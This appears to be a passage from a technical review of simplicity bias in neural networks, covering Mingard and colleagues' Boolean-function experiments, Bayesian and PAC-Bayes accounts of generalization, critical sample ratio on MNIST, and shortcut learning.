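They acknowledge that this method is strongly biased towards tables with low LZ complexity and low entropy. A shuffled table with 64 ones has only about a 1 in 2.4 × 10^37 chance of being 0101…, so the simple targets are practically always tables with very few ones or very few zeros. A plot of error against LZ complexity for such targets therefore largely shows how error varies with class balance. For some further experiments, they filled the table by repeating a short random string, which gives low LZ complexity without low entropy.

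In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. They compared the ordered network (σ_w = 1) with the chaotic one (σ_w = 8), using 1,000 initializations for each target. Training stopped once the network labelled every training input correctly. Their baseline was an unbiased learner, which picks at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training set and is wrong half the time on unseen inputs.

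Networks initialized with σ_w = 8 had a much higher error on simple targets than those initialized with σ_w = 1, but both did badly on very complex targets. Networks with other depths and weight scales followed the same pattern, with higher error the further they were into the chaotic regime.

The unbalanced targets do not undermine this comparison, since both kinds of network had to learn the same functions. However, a stronger preference for unbalanced tables would be enough to give the σ_w = 1 network its advantage, so the experiment does not show that LZ complexity is the right measure. σ_w also affects training as well as the prior, because large weights push tanh units into their flat regions, where gradients are small. Attributing the difference to the prior therefore requires separate evidence that trained networks follow it.

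### Simpler or more complex than the target

In the same runs, the function that Mingard and colleagues found most often at σ_w = 1 was typically simpler than the target, while the learned functions at σ_w = 8 were typically more complex. The gap between the two errors narrowed as the target became more complex, because a strong bias towards simple functions helps little when the target is not simple.

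A learned function's error therefore depends on how its complexity compares with the target's, and low complexity alone doesn't guarantee low error. For several targets, Mingard and colleagues examined every function that differs from the target on at most five inputs (about 276 million functions for each target) and a sample of functions that differ on more inputs. They looked for the functions with the smallest error at each LZ value, and the smallest errors overall occurred close to the target's complexity. A function whose complexity is far from the target's usually has to differ from the target on many inputs.

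A function can match the target's complexity and still have high error. For example, the function that copies the first of seven bits and the function that copies the last both have an LZ complexity of 21, but they disagree on half of all inputs. Matching the target's complexity is therefore close to necessary for low error, but far from sufficient. Nobody can check for this match in practice, because a person who knew the target's complexity would normally know the target.

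### A ceiling on complexity

To isolate the effect of simplicity from everything else a network does, Mingard and colleagues built a learner that considers only functions with an LZ complexity of at most K_M and picks at random among those with the fewest errors on the training set. With 100 training inputs, only 2^28 functions (about 268 million) fit the training set perfectly, few enough to list them all.

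When the ceiling was below the target's complexity, the learner usually could not fit all the training examples. Its generalization error was lowest when the ceiling equalled the target's complexity. Above that point, the error grew roughly in proportion to K_M, because more wrong functions also fitted the examples.

A short calculation, much like the one for random formulas, explains this growth. A function with error ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−mε). If the learner can choose from N functions, the probability that any function with an error of at least ε fits is at most N e^(−mε). Setting this equal to a small number δ gives a limit that holds with probability 1 − δ:

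ε ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If about 2^K functions fall under the ceiling, ln N is about K ln 2. With 100 examples, each extra bit of K therefore raises the limit by about 0.7 percentage points.

The formula depends only on the number of functions, not on how simple they are. A list of a thousand patternless tables would give the same guarantee as a list of the thousand simplest ones, provided that one table on the list fits the examples. For example, Mingard and colleagues consider the functions with exactly 32 ones. Restricting a learner to these makes the list more than 10^8 times shorter, although most of the remaining functions have no pattern. Limiting complexity is one natural way to shorten the list, but it helps only if the target stays on the list.

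The researchers imposed the same ceiling on neural networks by training thousands of them and discarding every learned function above the limit. At σ_w = 1, raising the ceiling beyond the target's complexity hardly changed the error. They found no learned functions with K above about 70, so the higher ceilings removed nothing. At σ_w = 8, they found none below about 70. The strong bias of the σ_w = 1 network thus limits complexity much as an explicit ceiling does, without anyone having to set the limit in advance.

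### Parity and other awkward targets

A few hand-picked targets distinguish the measures better than the large samples do. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on Boolean functions of five bits, using 16 of the 32 inputs. A network with σ_w = 1 learned the copying function, whose truth table repeats 0011. It generalized less well on the agreement function, whose truth table repeats 1001 and which random networks had never produced. The two functions have the same LZ complexity, so the prior probability P(f) predicted the difference in error but LZ complexity did not.

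On five-bit parity, the network did worse than random guessing. A bias towards low sensitivity could explain this, because a network that tends to give an unseen input the same label as the neighbouring training inputs will mislabel more than half of the unseen inputs.

Networks trained on 100 of the 128 seven-bit inputs generalized well on both parity and the table that repeats 1001. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may be part of the reason. However, the parity result is harder to explain in terms of sensitivity, because an unseen input now has on average 5.5 of its seven neighbours in the training set, all with the opposite label. A network guided only by low sensitivity should therefore get nearly every unseen input wrong.

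LZ complexity fits both outcomes better than sensitivity does. The five-bit parity table splits into nine words, about as many as a random table of 32 bits, so by this measure parity has no advantage over the other functions that fit the training data. The seven-bit table splits into 13 words, while a table that matches parity on the 100 training inputs and is arbitrary elsewhere would usually have many more. Random networks almost never compute parity, which favoured sensitivity over LZ complexity, whereas this training result favours LZ complexity. However, it covers only one target, and the two experiments differ in both the number of bits and the share of the table that the network saw (50% and 78%).

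### Prior times likelihood

If the prior determines what a network learns, it should be possible to calculate the outcome of training from random networks alone. Bayes' rule gives the recipe. Let S be the training set and P(S|f) the likelihood, which is 1 if f labels every training input correctly and 0 otherwise. The posterior, the probability of f once the training labels are known, is

P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S),

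where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S. The rule describes a learner that draws random weights again and again until the network happens to fit the training set. If two functions both fit, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities. The data eliminate functions, and the prior decides among the survivors.

The number of functions is too large for this calculation, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by LZ complexity. For each K they averaged (1 − ε)^m, the approximate chance that a function fits m examples, over the five functions with the smallest error, multiplied the result by the prior over complexity P(K), and rescaled the products so that they add up to 1:

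P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m over the five best functions at K.

This formula separates the effect of the target, which enters through the average, from the effect of the network, which enters through P(K). The average peaks near the target's complexity, and the peak gets sharper as m grows. At σ_w = 1, P(K) is nearly flat, so the product peaks at about the same complexity as the average. At σ_w = 8, P(K) rises steeply with complexity and shifts the peak to a higher complexity.

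The predicted distributions agreed well with those of networks trained with advSGD, for targets of various complexities and several training set sizes. Using only the best function at each K, or the best fifty, made little difference. The formula also suggests that extra data should help chaotic networks most, because it sharpens the peak, so P(K) shifts it less. In runs with 32, 64 and 100 training examples, Mingard and colleagues found that a larger training set had a stronger effect at σ_w = 4 and σ_w = 8 than at σ_w = 1.

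The expression (1 − ε)^m overestimates how often a function with errors fits the training set, because training sets in these experiments never contain the same input twice. With 64 of the 128 inputs in the training set, a function that is wrong on five inputs fits about 3% of the time, but the expression gives 8%. More seriously, the formula multiplies the total probability of all functions at a given K by the success rate of the best five, which assumes that good functions make up a similar share of the probability at every K. Mingard and colleagues call this a strong approximation, justify it by the fact that it works, and would like to find a reason to expect that in advance. Calculating the errors also requires the target's complete truth table, so the method explains how the prior and the data combine but cannot forecast the error on a problem whose answer is unknown.

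### Does gradient descent follow the prior?

In practice, people train networks with SGD, which adjusts the weights step by step from one starting point, rather than by drawing random weights until they fit. The Bayesian account therefore depends on whether SGD reaches each function about as often as random sampling would.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this for individual functions. They chose a target with an LZ complexity of 84 and trained the 7-bit network on sets of 118 inputs, leaving ten unseen inputs and 1,024 functions consistent with each training set. For each function, they compared how often training found it to its probability under the corresponding Gaussian process. The two values were close, with some scatter.

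The test did not show how training chooses between very different functions, because every candidate agreed with the target on at least 92% of inputs. The match was good when the weights in the Gaussian process had a standard deviation of 10, but significantly worse when the standard deviation was 1. The networks were trained with advSGD or Adam, both variants of SGD, because plain SGD did not reach zero training error.

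Mingard and colleagues later ran a comparison with fewer training examples (32, 64 and 100) and three targets. Instead of an exact Gaussian process, they used a network with layers of 16,384 units and trained only its last layer, which closely approximates Bayesian sampling. The learned functions had much the same distribution of LZ complexity as those from ordinary training. This comparison covers a wider range of functions than the earlier test, but in less detail, since two methods can produce the same distribution of complexity while favouring different functions at each level of complexity.

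The broadest evidence comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020), which compares the probability that SGD finds a given function to that function's Bayesian posterior probability, for a range of architectures and datasets. The two correlated "remarkably well", and the posterior strongly favoured functions with low error and low complexity. Mingard concludes that networks with far more weights than examples generalize mainly because of the bias of the parameter-function map, not a special property of SGD. The argument is persuasive because the Bayesian calculation uses no information about SGD.

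The agreement is only approximate. Mingard and colleagues report remaining differences that depend on settings such as batch size, learning rate and optimizer. Small batches, for example, can improve accuracy by up to five percentage points, according to earlier work they review. They separate explaining why networks generalize at all from making a good network better, and claim to address only the first. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that a strong correlation with the prior can still leave out differences that matter to anyone who builds networks.

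Other researchers instead attribute good generalization to gradient descent itself. For linear models with separable classes, it provably converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, which often generalizes well. Gaussian processes also lack feature learning, in which training adapts the signals in the hidden layers to the data. Mingard and colleagues expect feature learning to be important on large datasets, and they accept that SGD may add useful biases of its own. Valle Pérez and colleagues reported that, after training on images, the weights had a much smaller variance than the priors used in their calculations, which might mean that SGD finds better solutions than sampling from the prior would.

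### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

By a general theorem, every learner has an error of exactly 50% on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible targets, equally weighted. No preference for simplicity can improve this average. The proof for Boolean functions considers any unseen input and pairs each target with the one that differs from it only on that input. Both targets produce the same training data, so the learner gives the same answer for both (or the same probabilities, if it is random). Since the two targets have opposite values on that input, the learner's error there averages 50% over the pair.

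The theorem therefore rules out a proof that simple functions generalize better whatever the target. It still allows a large advantage on simple targets, because these are a tiny fraction of all targets. Suppose a learner made no errors on any seven-bit function with a Kolmogorov complexity below 64 bits. There are fewer than 2^64 such functions among 2^128, so its average error on all the others would exceed 50% by less than 3 × 10^-20, which is too little for any experiment to detect.

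Mingard and colleagues give the five-bit parity result as an example of this compensation. The theorem requires better-than-chance performance on some targets to be offset by worse-than-chance performance on others, but it does not determine which targets those are, and the loss could be spread thinly over billions of complex functions. The network's poor performance on parity, a function with a very short description, therefore reflects the network's particular bias.

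The theorem also gives every target the same weight, which amounts to assuming that the labels are coin tosses. Under that assumption, nothing can be learned from examples. Anyone who expects a problem to have some regularity rejects the assumption, and a bias then helps to the extent that it matches the problem's actual regularity.

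## Predicting generalization on images and other real data

Experimenters can check all 128 inputs of a seven-bit Boolean function, but an image of 784 black or white pixels has 2^784 possible versions, and they know the correct label for only a few thousand of them. Several complexity measures therefore can't be used on images. Researchers could relate the error on Boolean functions to the complexity of a target they had chosen, but the rule behind a set of photographs is unknown, so any prediction of the error has to be based on the network, the training examples or both.

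### Measures that work without a truth table

LZ complexity of a truth table, expression size, decision-tree size and Fourier degree all require the full list of inputs, not just a sample. Label entropy can be estimated from a sample, but it is not very informative about a trained network. If the ten classes are equally common, a network that fits the training set usually assigns new images to the classes in roughly equal shares, so its label entropy is high whether or not its predictions are correct.

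Measures of local change remain usable. Average sensitivity and the critical sample ratio (CSR) are averages over inputs, so a random sample gives a good estimate. A complete Fourier transform needs a grid over the whole input space, but an experimenter can still measure how fast a network's output oscillates along a straight line between two images.

Local smoothness is also a stronger constraint on real images than on arbitrary pixel patterns. Mingard and colleagues review estimates of the effective dimension (roughly the number of independent ways the images vary) of two standard datasets. It is about 15 for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and about 35 for CIFAR10, whose images have 3,072 values. With regions half a unit wide, a locally constant function on MNIST then has about 2^15 = 32,768 regions to label instead of 2^784, few enough to list their labels.

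CSR does not take full advantage of this. Its search changes each pixel independently, and most such changes produce images that no longer look like digits. CSR can therefore count boundaries that no real image would cross. Mingard and colleagues chose CSR because they had no easily calculated complexity measure for functions on images that was independent of the network.

### Critical sample ratio and test error

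Arpit and colleagues, who introduced CSR, used it to compare networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise. Networks that had memorized random labels had more critical samples than networks that had learned the real ones. This result is expected if memorization requires a more complicated function, but it also follows almost directly from the definition of CSR, which counts images near boundaries. To fit a wrong label on an image, a network has to put a boundary between that image and similar images with the right label.

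To relate CSR to test error, Mingard and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on 1,000 MNIST images until they fit every training label, then measured each network's error and CSR on 1,000 other images. They repeated this with 25% and then 50% of the training labels corrupted, which makes the target more complex. The results resembled those for Boolean functions. Networks with a stronger simplicity bias did significantly better on the clean labels, and their advantage shrank as corruption increased.

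These results are scatter plots without a correlation coefficient, so they don't quantify how well CSR predicts error. They also mix several kinds of comparison. CSR could distinguish clean labels from corrupted ones, or strongly biased networks from weakly biased ones, without helping to choose between two networks with the same training data and distribution of initial weights.

A pooled comparison can be misleading. Suppose three levels of label corruption give average CSRs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and average errors of 10%, 30% and 50%. Within each level, CSR and error vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 5 percentage points. The correlation over all networks is then 0.91, although CSR doesn't help predict which network at a given level has the lower error. The comparison between differently biased networks on the same labels is more informative, but it still compares groups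 rather than individual networks.

The published descriptions of the experiment also differ. The figure in the journal article describes 1,000 training and 1,000 test images. An appendix to the 2023 preprint describes MNIST reduced to two classes, with 10,000 training and 100 test images. It also defines the search box without stating its size. The number of classes matters because random guessing is wrong half the time with two classes and 90% of the time with ten.

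Mingard and colleagues also varied the network instead of the labels. They trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR10 images, at three depths and with different values of the initial weight spread σ_w. The error rose as σ_w or the depth increased, which moved the networks further into the chaotic regime. Random networks in that regime have high CSRs, so the result fits the idea that a bias towards simple functions helps on images. It does not show that CSR is the reason, because σ_w also affects training. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the likelihoods for these larger systems, so they rely on the similarity to the Boolean case. They acknowledge that fully connected networks are far from the best image classifiers, but defend using them because they are easy to interpret.

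None of this work compares CSR with another complexity measure on the same image networks. That comparison was missing in 2023, and the 2025 article still uses only CSR for its image experiments. The image results therefore lack the agreement among proxies that supports the Boolean results.

### The prior probability of the training labels

The marginal likelihood, P(S), measures how well a network's prior suits the data without requiring a proxy for complexity. It is the probability that a network with random weights labels every image in the training set S correctly, and it is the denominator in Bayes' rule. An experimenter can calculate it before any training, from the training set alone.

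Valle Pérez and colleagues use P(S) in a PAC-Bayes bound, where "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". The bound limits the error of a learner that draws functions from a prior and keeps those that fit the training data.

Call a function bad if its error is above ε. A bad function fits m independent examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m. Averaged over training sets, the bad functions that fit the examples therefore have a total prior probability below (1 − ε)^m. In all but a fraction δ of training sets, their total is at most (1 − ε)^m / δ, since otherwise the average would be higher. All functions that fit, good and bad, have a total prior probability of P(S). After training, the share that belongs to bad functions is thus at most

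(1 − ε)^m / (δ P(S)).

This share is small when mε is well above ln(1/P(S)) + ln(1/δ). The larger P(S) is, the smaller the ε for which this holds.

The exact version, which goes back to David McAllester and to John Langford and Matthias Seeger, is

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1),

where ε is now the average error of the functions that the learner draws, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set.

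A related bound uses the probability P(f) of the one function that the network has learned:

error of f ≤ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If all N functions are equally likely, P(f) is 1/N and the formula reduces to the earlier bound based on counting functions. Complexity affects these bounds only through the prior. A complex function gets a weak guarantee because its P(f) is low, and so does a simple function whose P(f) is low.

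### What the numbers mean

To calculate P(S) for 10,000 images, Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, as they had done for untrained networks. They reduced each dataset to two classes by giving the first five original classes one label and the rest the other. They trained a convolutional network with four layers and a fully connected network with one hidden layer, and averaged the errors over eight initializations. The values of −log₂ P(S) in the last column of the table are calculated from their bounds by solving the formula for P(S) with δ = 0.01.

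| Dataset | Network | Test error | Bound on error | −log₂ P(S), in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.023 | 0.134 | about 2,050 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 0.031 | 0.169 | about 2,650 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Convolutional | 0.071 | 0.175 | about 2,750 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | 0.070 | 0.188 | about 2,980 |
| CIFAR10 | Convolutional | 0.320 | 0.485 | about 9,550 |
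| CIFAR10 | Fully connected | 0.341 | 0.518 | about 10,500 |

If every labelling of the 10,000 images were equally likely, −log₂ P(S) would be 10,000 bits and the bound would be 50%, the error of random guessing. The convolutional network's prior gives the true MNIST labels a probability of about 2^(−2,050), which is 2^7,950 times as high as under a uniform prior and enough to guarantee an error below 13.4%. The actual error is about a sixth of that bound.

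The bound for CIFAR10 is closer to the true error in relative terms but much less informative. It guarantees an error of at most 48.5%, which is hardly better than guessing, although the network classifies 68% of new images correctly. For the fully connected network, the bound is above 50%, which, taken at face value, means that its prior makes the true labels less likely than coin tosses would. The network still generalizes, so a low P(S) does not rule out useful learning.

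When Valle Pérez and colleagues randomized more of the labels, the generalization error and the bound both rose on all three datasets, while P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude. All these networks fitted their training labels perfectly, so the difference could not have shown up in their training error.

These figures are estimates, not guarantees for the trained networks. The theorem covers a learner that samples functions in proportion to their prior probability, and Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent behaves in roughly the same way. They say this assumption most needs further testing. Their approximation of the Gaussian-process probabilities also seems too high, and overestimating P(S) makes the bound too low. On MNIST, the gap between the bounds and the measured errors is large enough to allow for such mistakes, but on CIFAR10 the bound guarantees so little that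 a small correction would leave it guaranteeing nothing.

### Description length

The last column of the table is also a description length. Given the images and the prior, a Shannon code can encode the labels in about −log₂ P(S) bits. For MNIST, this is about 0.2 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. Unlike the other description lengths in this subject, it measures the labels relative to a particular network and needs no universal machine or compression program.

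The chain rule of probability shows what this length has to do with generalization. P(S) is the product of the probabilities that the Bayesian learner gives to each label after it has seen all the earlier ones:

P(S) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(y_m | y₁, …, y_(m−1)).

Each factor measures how well the learner predicts one unseen example, so a short code means that the learner predicted well on average as the training set grew from zero to m examples.

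This average can differ from performance at the end. A learner that starts badly and improves quickly may have a lower P(S) than one that starts well and then stops improving. Confident mistakes also lower P(S) sharply, because giving the true label a probability of 1% adds 6.6 bits to −log₂ P(S). Both effects could explain how a network can average more than one bit per CIFAR10 label and still classify two thirds of new images correctly. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showed in 2022 that, for such reasons, a model with a higher marginal likelihood can generalize worse. They proposed scoring only the predictions for later examples.

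### How to test a predictor

The six rows of the table also show how easily a predictor can look better than it is. The bound ranks 14 of the 15 possible pairs of rows in the same order as the error. This gives a Kendall's rank correlation, the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of wrongly ordered ones, of 0.87. But 12 of the pairs compare different datasets, and it is easy to guess without the bound that photographs are harder to classify than digits. Only three pairs compare two networks on the same data. The bound orders two of these correctly and one wrongly, though the errors in that one differ by just 0.1 percentage points. The priors in these three pairs also differ, because Valle Pérez and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for the weights of the convolutional network and 10 for those of the fully connected one.

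In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and tested how well more than 40 measures predicted their generalization. They systematically varied settings such as depth, width and learning rate. They also calculated each measure's rank correlation with generalization among networks that differed in only one setting, because a measure that merely tracks depth can't distinguish between networks of the same depth. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some ranked the networks in the wrong order. Measures of sharpness, which is how quickly the training error grows when the weights change, did best.

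A measure can predict generalization well on average and still fail consistently in some settings. In 2020, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a measure should be judged by its worst setting, because a true explanation of generalization should still hold when the width of a layer changes. By that standard, measures with good averages looked much weaker. The CSR results on MNIST have not passed either the average or the worst-case test, because they cover one type of network on one small dataset.

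The success of sharpness in predicting generalization may be linked to the prior. If the training error stays low over a large region of weight space, the functions in that region take up a large share of all weight settings. Valle Pérez and colleagues point to an experiment by Lei Wu and colleagues (2017), who used extra "attack" data to push a standard network towards solutions that generalized badly. The test error ranged from a few percent to nearly 100% and correlated closely with a measure of flatness, the opposite of sharpness. Wu and colleagues suggested that solutions that generalize well also occupy far larger volumes of weight space than those that generalize badly. Valle Pérez and colleagues propose that the volumes differ because of simplicity.

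Sharpness has the flaw that it can differ between weight settings that produce the same function. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the sharpness but not the function. P(f) avoids this flaw because it counts all weight settings that produce the function, regardless of which one training finds.

Sensitivity has also been tested more broadly than CSR. In 2018, Roman Novak and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks on image datasets and measured how strongly the output responded to tiny changes in the input. Networks that responded less near the training data tended to generalize better, and the measure was informative even about individual test images. The result on individual images is closer to the comparison missing from the CSR results, because all of a network's predictions come from the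 same weights and training set. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (2025), Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues randomly altered parts of the input and found that transformers were less sensitive than convolutional networks and LSTMs on both vision and language tasks. This is a difference between architectures, and to predict error, sensitivity would also have to rank networks within each architecture.

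### Effective degrees of freedom

Mingard and colleagues quote a question about neural networks that the statistician Leo Breiman listed as open in 1995: "What is the effective number of parameters?" The actual number of parameters is a poor guide to test error. As a network grows, its test error can rise until it has about as many parameters as training examples and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Pruning, which removes weights after training, can cut a network to less than 10% of its original parameters without making it less accurate.

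Effective degrees of freedom measure how strongly predictions depend on the training labels. For many methods, the prediction at an input x is a weighted sum of those labels,

ŷ(x) = s₁(x) y₁ + … + s_m(x) y_m.

The classical definition of degrees of freedom adds up the weight that each training label has in the prediction for its own input. A method that always predicts the overall average has one degree of freedom. A method that reproduces all m training labels has m, because each label has weight 1 at its own input.

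The classical version therefore cannot distinguish the networks in these experiments, which fit all their training labels. In 2023, Alicia Curth, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed using the sum of the squared weights s_i(x)² to calculate an effective number of parameters at unseen inputs. This number is low for a method that averages many labels to predict a new point, even if the method fits the training data exactly. When they plotted test error against this number for linear regression, trees and boosting, the double descent curves became U-shaped, as in the classical picture. In 2024, they extended the measure to neural networks by approximating training as a long series of small linear steps.

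For very wide networks, theory shows how the degrees of freedom are divided. Such a network behaves like a kernel method, and its kernel has eigenfunctions with eigenvalues λ_i, like the parities of the Boolean case. James Simon and colleagues showed in 2021 that, with m examples and an exact fit, the network learns a share of about

L_i = λ_i / (λ_i + κ)

of each eigenfunction, where the constant κ makes all the shares add up to m. Every kernel thus has the same total to spend, one unit per example, and kernels differ only in how they distribute it.

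Suppose ten eigenfunctions have eigenvalue 1, a thousand have eigenvalue 0.001, and there are 100 examples. Solving for κ gives 0.0101. The network then learns 99% of each of the first ten eigenfunctions but only 9% of each of the others. It generalizes almost perfectly if the target consists of the first ten, and hardly at all if the target consists of the others. These fractions sum to 100 in both cases, so the number of degrees of freedom alone cannot predict the error, which depends on whether the target matches the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues.

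This kernel theory needs no complexity measure, and its predictions are much more detailed than a rank correlation. Mingard and colleagues accept that it describes precisely how a kernel must match the task, but argue that it does not explain why kernels derived from neural networks so often match real data. They propose simplicity as the explanation. The two accounts are hard to combine because kernel theory mostly predicts continuous values, while the work on simplicity bias concerns discrete labels.

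### When a simpler function is worse

All these predictors concern generalization to new examples from the same source as the training data, but a network can do well on such examples for the wrong reason. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues stacked MNIST digits on CIFAR10 photographs, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Trained networks relied on the digit alone. Shuffling the digits between test images reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made no difference.

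Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. More data of the same kind does not help a Bayesian learner choose between the function that uses the digit and the function that uses the vehicle. Both fit every training example, so their relative probability after training depends only on the prior. P(S) would not reveal the problem either. An easy shortcut makes the labels more probable, so the bound on the error is low, and this bound is correct for images that contain the same shortcut.

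*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when a problem has resisted solution for decades, a trivial solution that appears to work is suspect, even if it passes a test on held-out data. The paper proposes using a low-capacity network to detect shortcuts. If such a network can solve the task, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. This approach does not reject Occam's razor in general, and it depends on knowing in advance that the problem is hard.

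Mingard and colleagues treat shortcuts and excessive simplicity as secondary to the question of why networks generalize at all. That is reasonable when measuring error on test data similar to the training data, but a low-complexity function may be the one that fails when the network has to work in a new hospital or on a different camera.

When data are noisy, a function simpler than the true one can generalize better. Random errors make data look more complex than the process that produced them, and Mingard and colleagues point out that a bias towards simplicity can then help by preventing a model from fitting the errors. The networks trained on corrupted MNIST labels could not benefit fully from this bias, because training continued until they had fitted every wrong label.

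Other tasks need functions that change rapidly. A network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour has to reproduce the picture's edges and textures. Matthew Tancik and colleagues showed in 2020 that standard ReLU networks learn a blurred version, and that passing the coordinates through sine and cosine functions first restores the detail. The task has only two input dimensions and plenty of training points, so it hardly needs a strong bias towards smoothness to fill the gaps between them.

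Teney and colleagues searched for such cases more systematically in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025). Their earlier work had traced much of the bias in random networks to the activation function, so they learned a new activation function for each task. On image classification, the best learned functions were nearly identical to ReLU and its smoother relatives. On tabular data, some regression problems, datasets with shortcuts and arithmetic tasks, the learned functions gave networks a prior that favored more complex functions than ReLU does, and they performed better.
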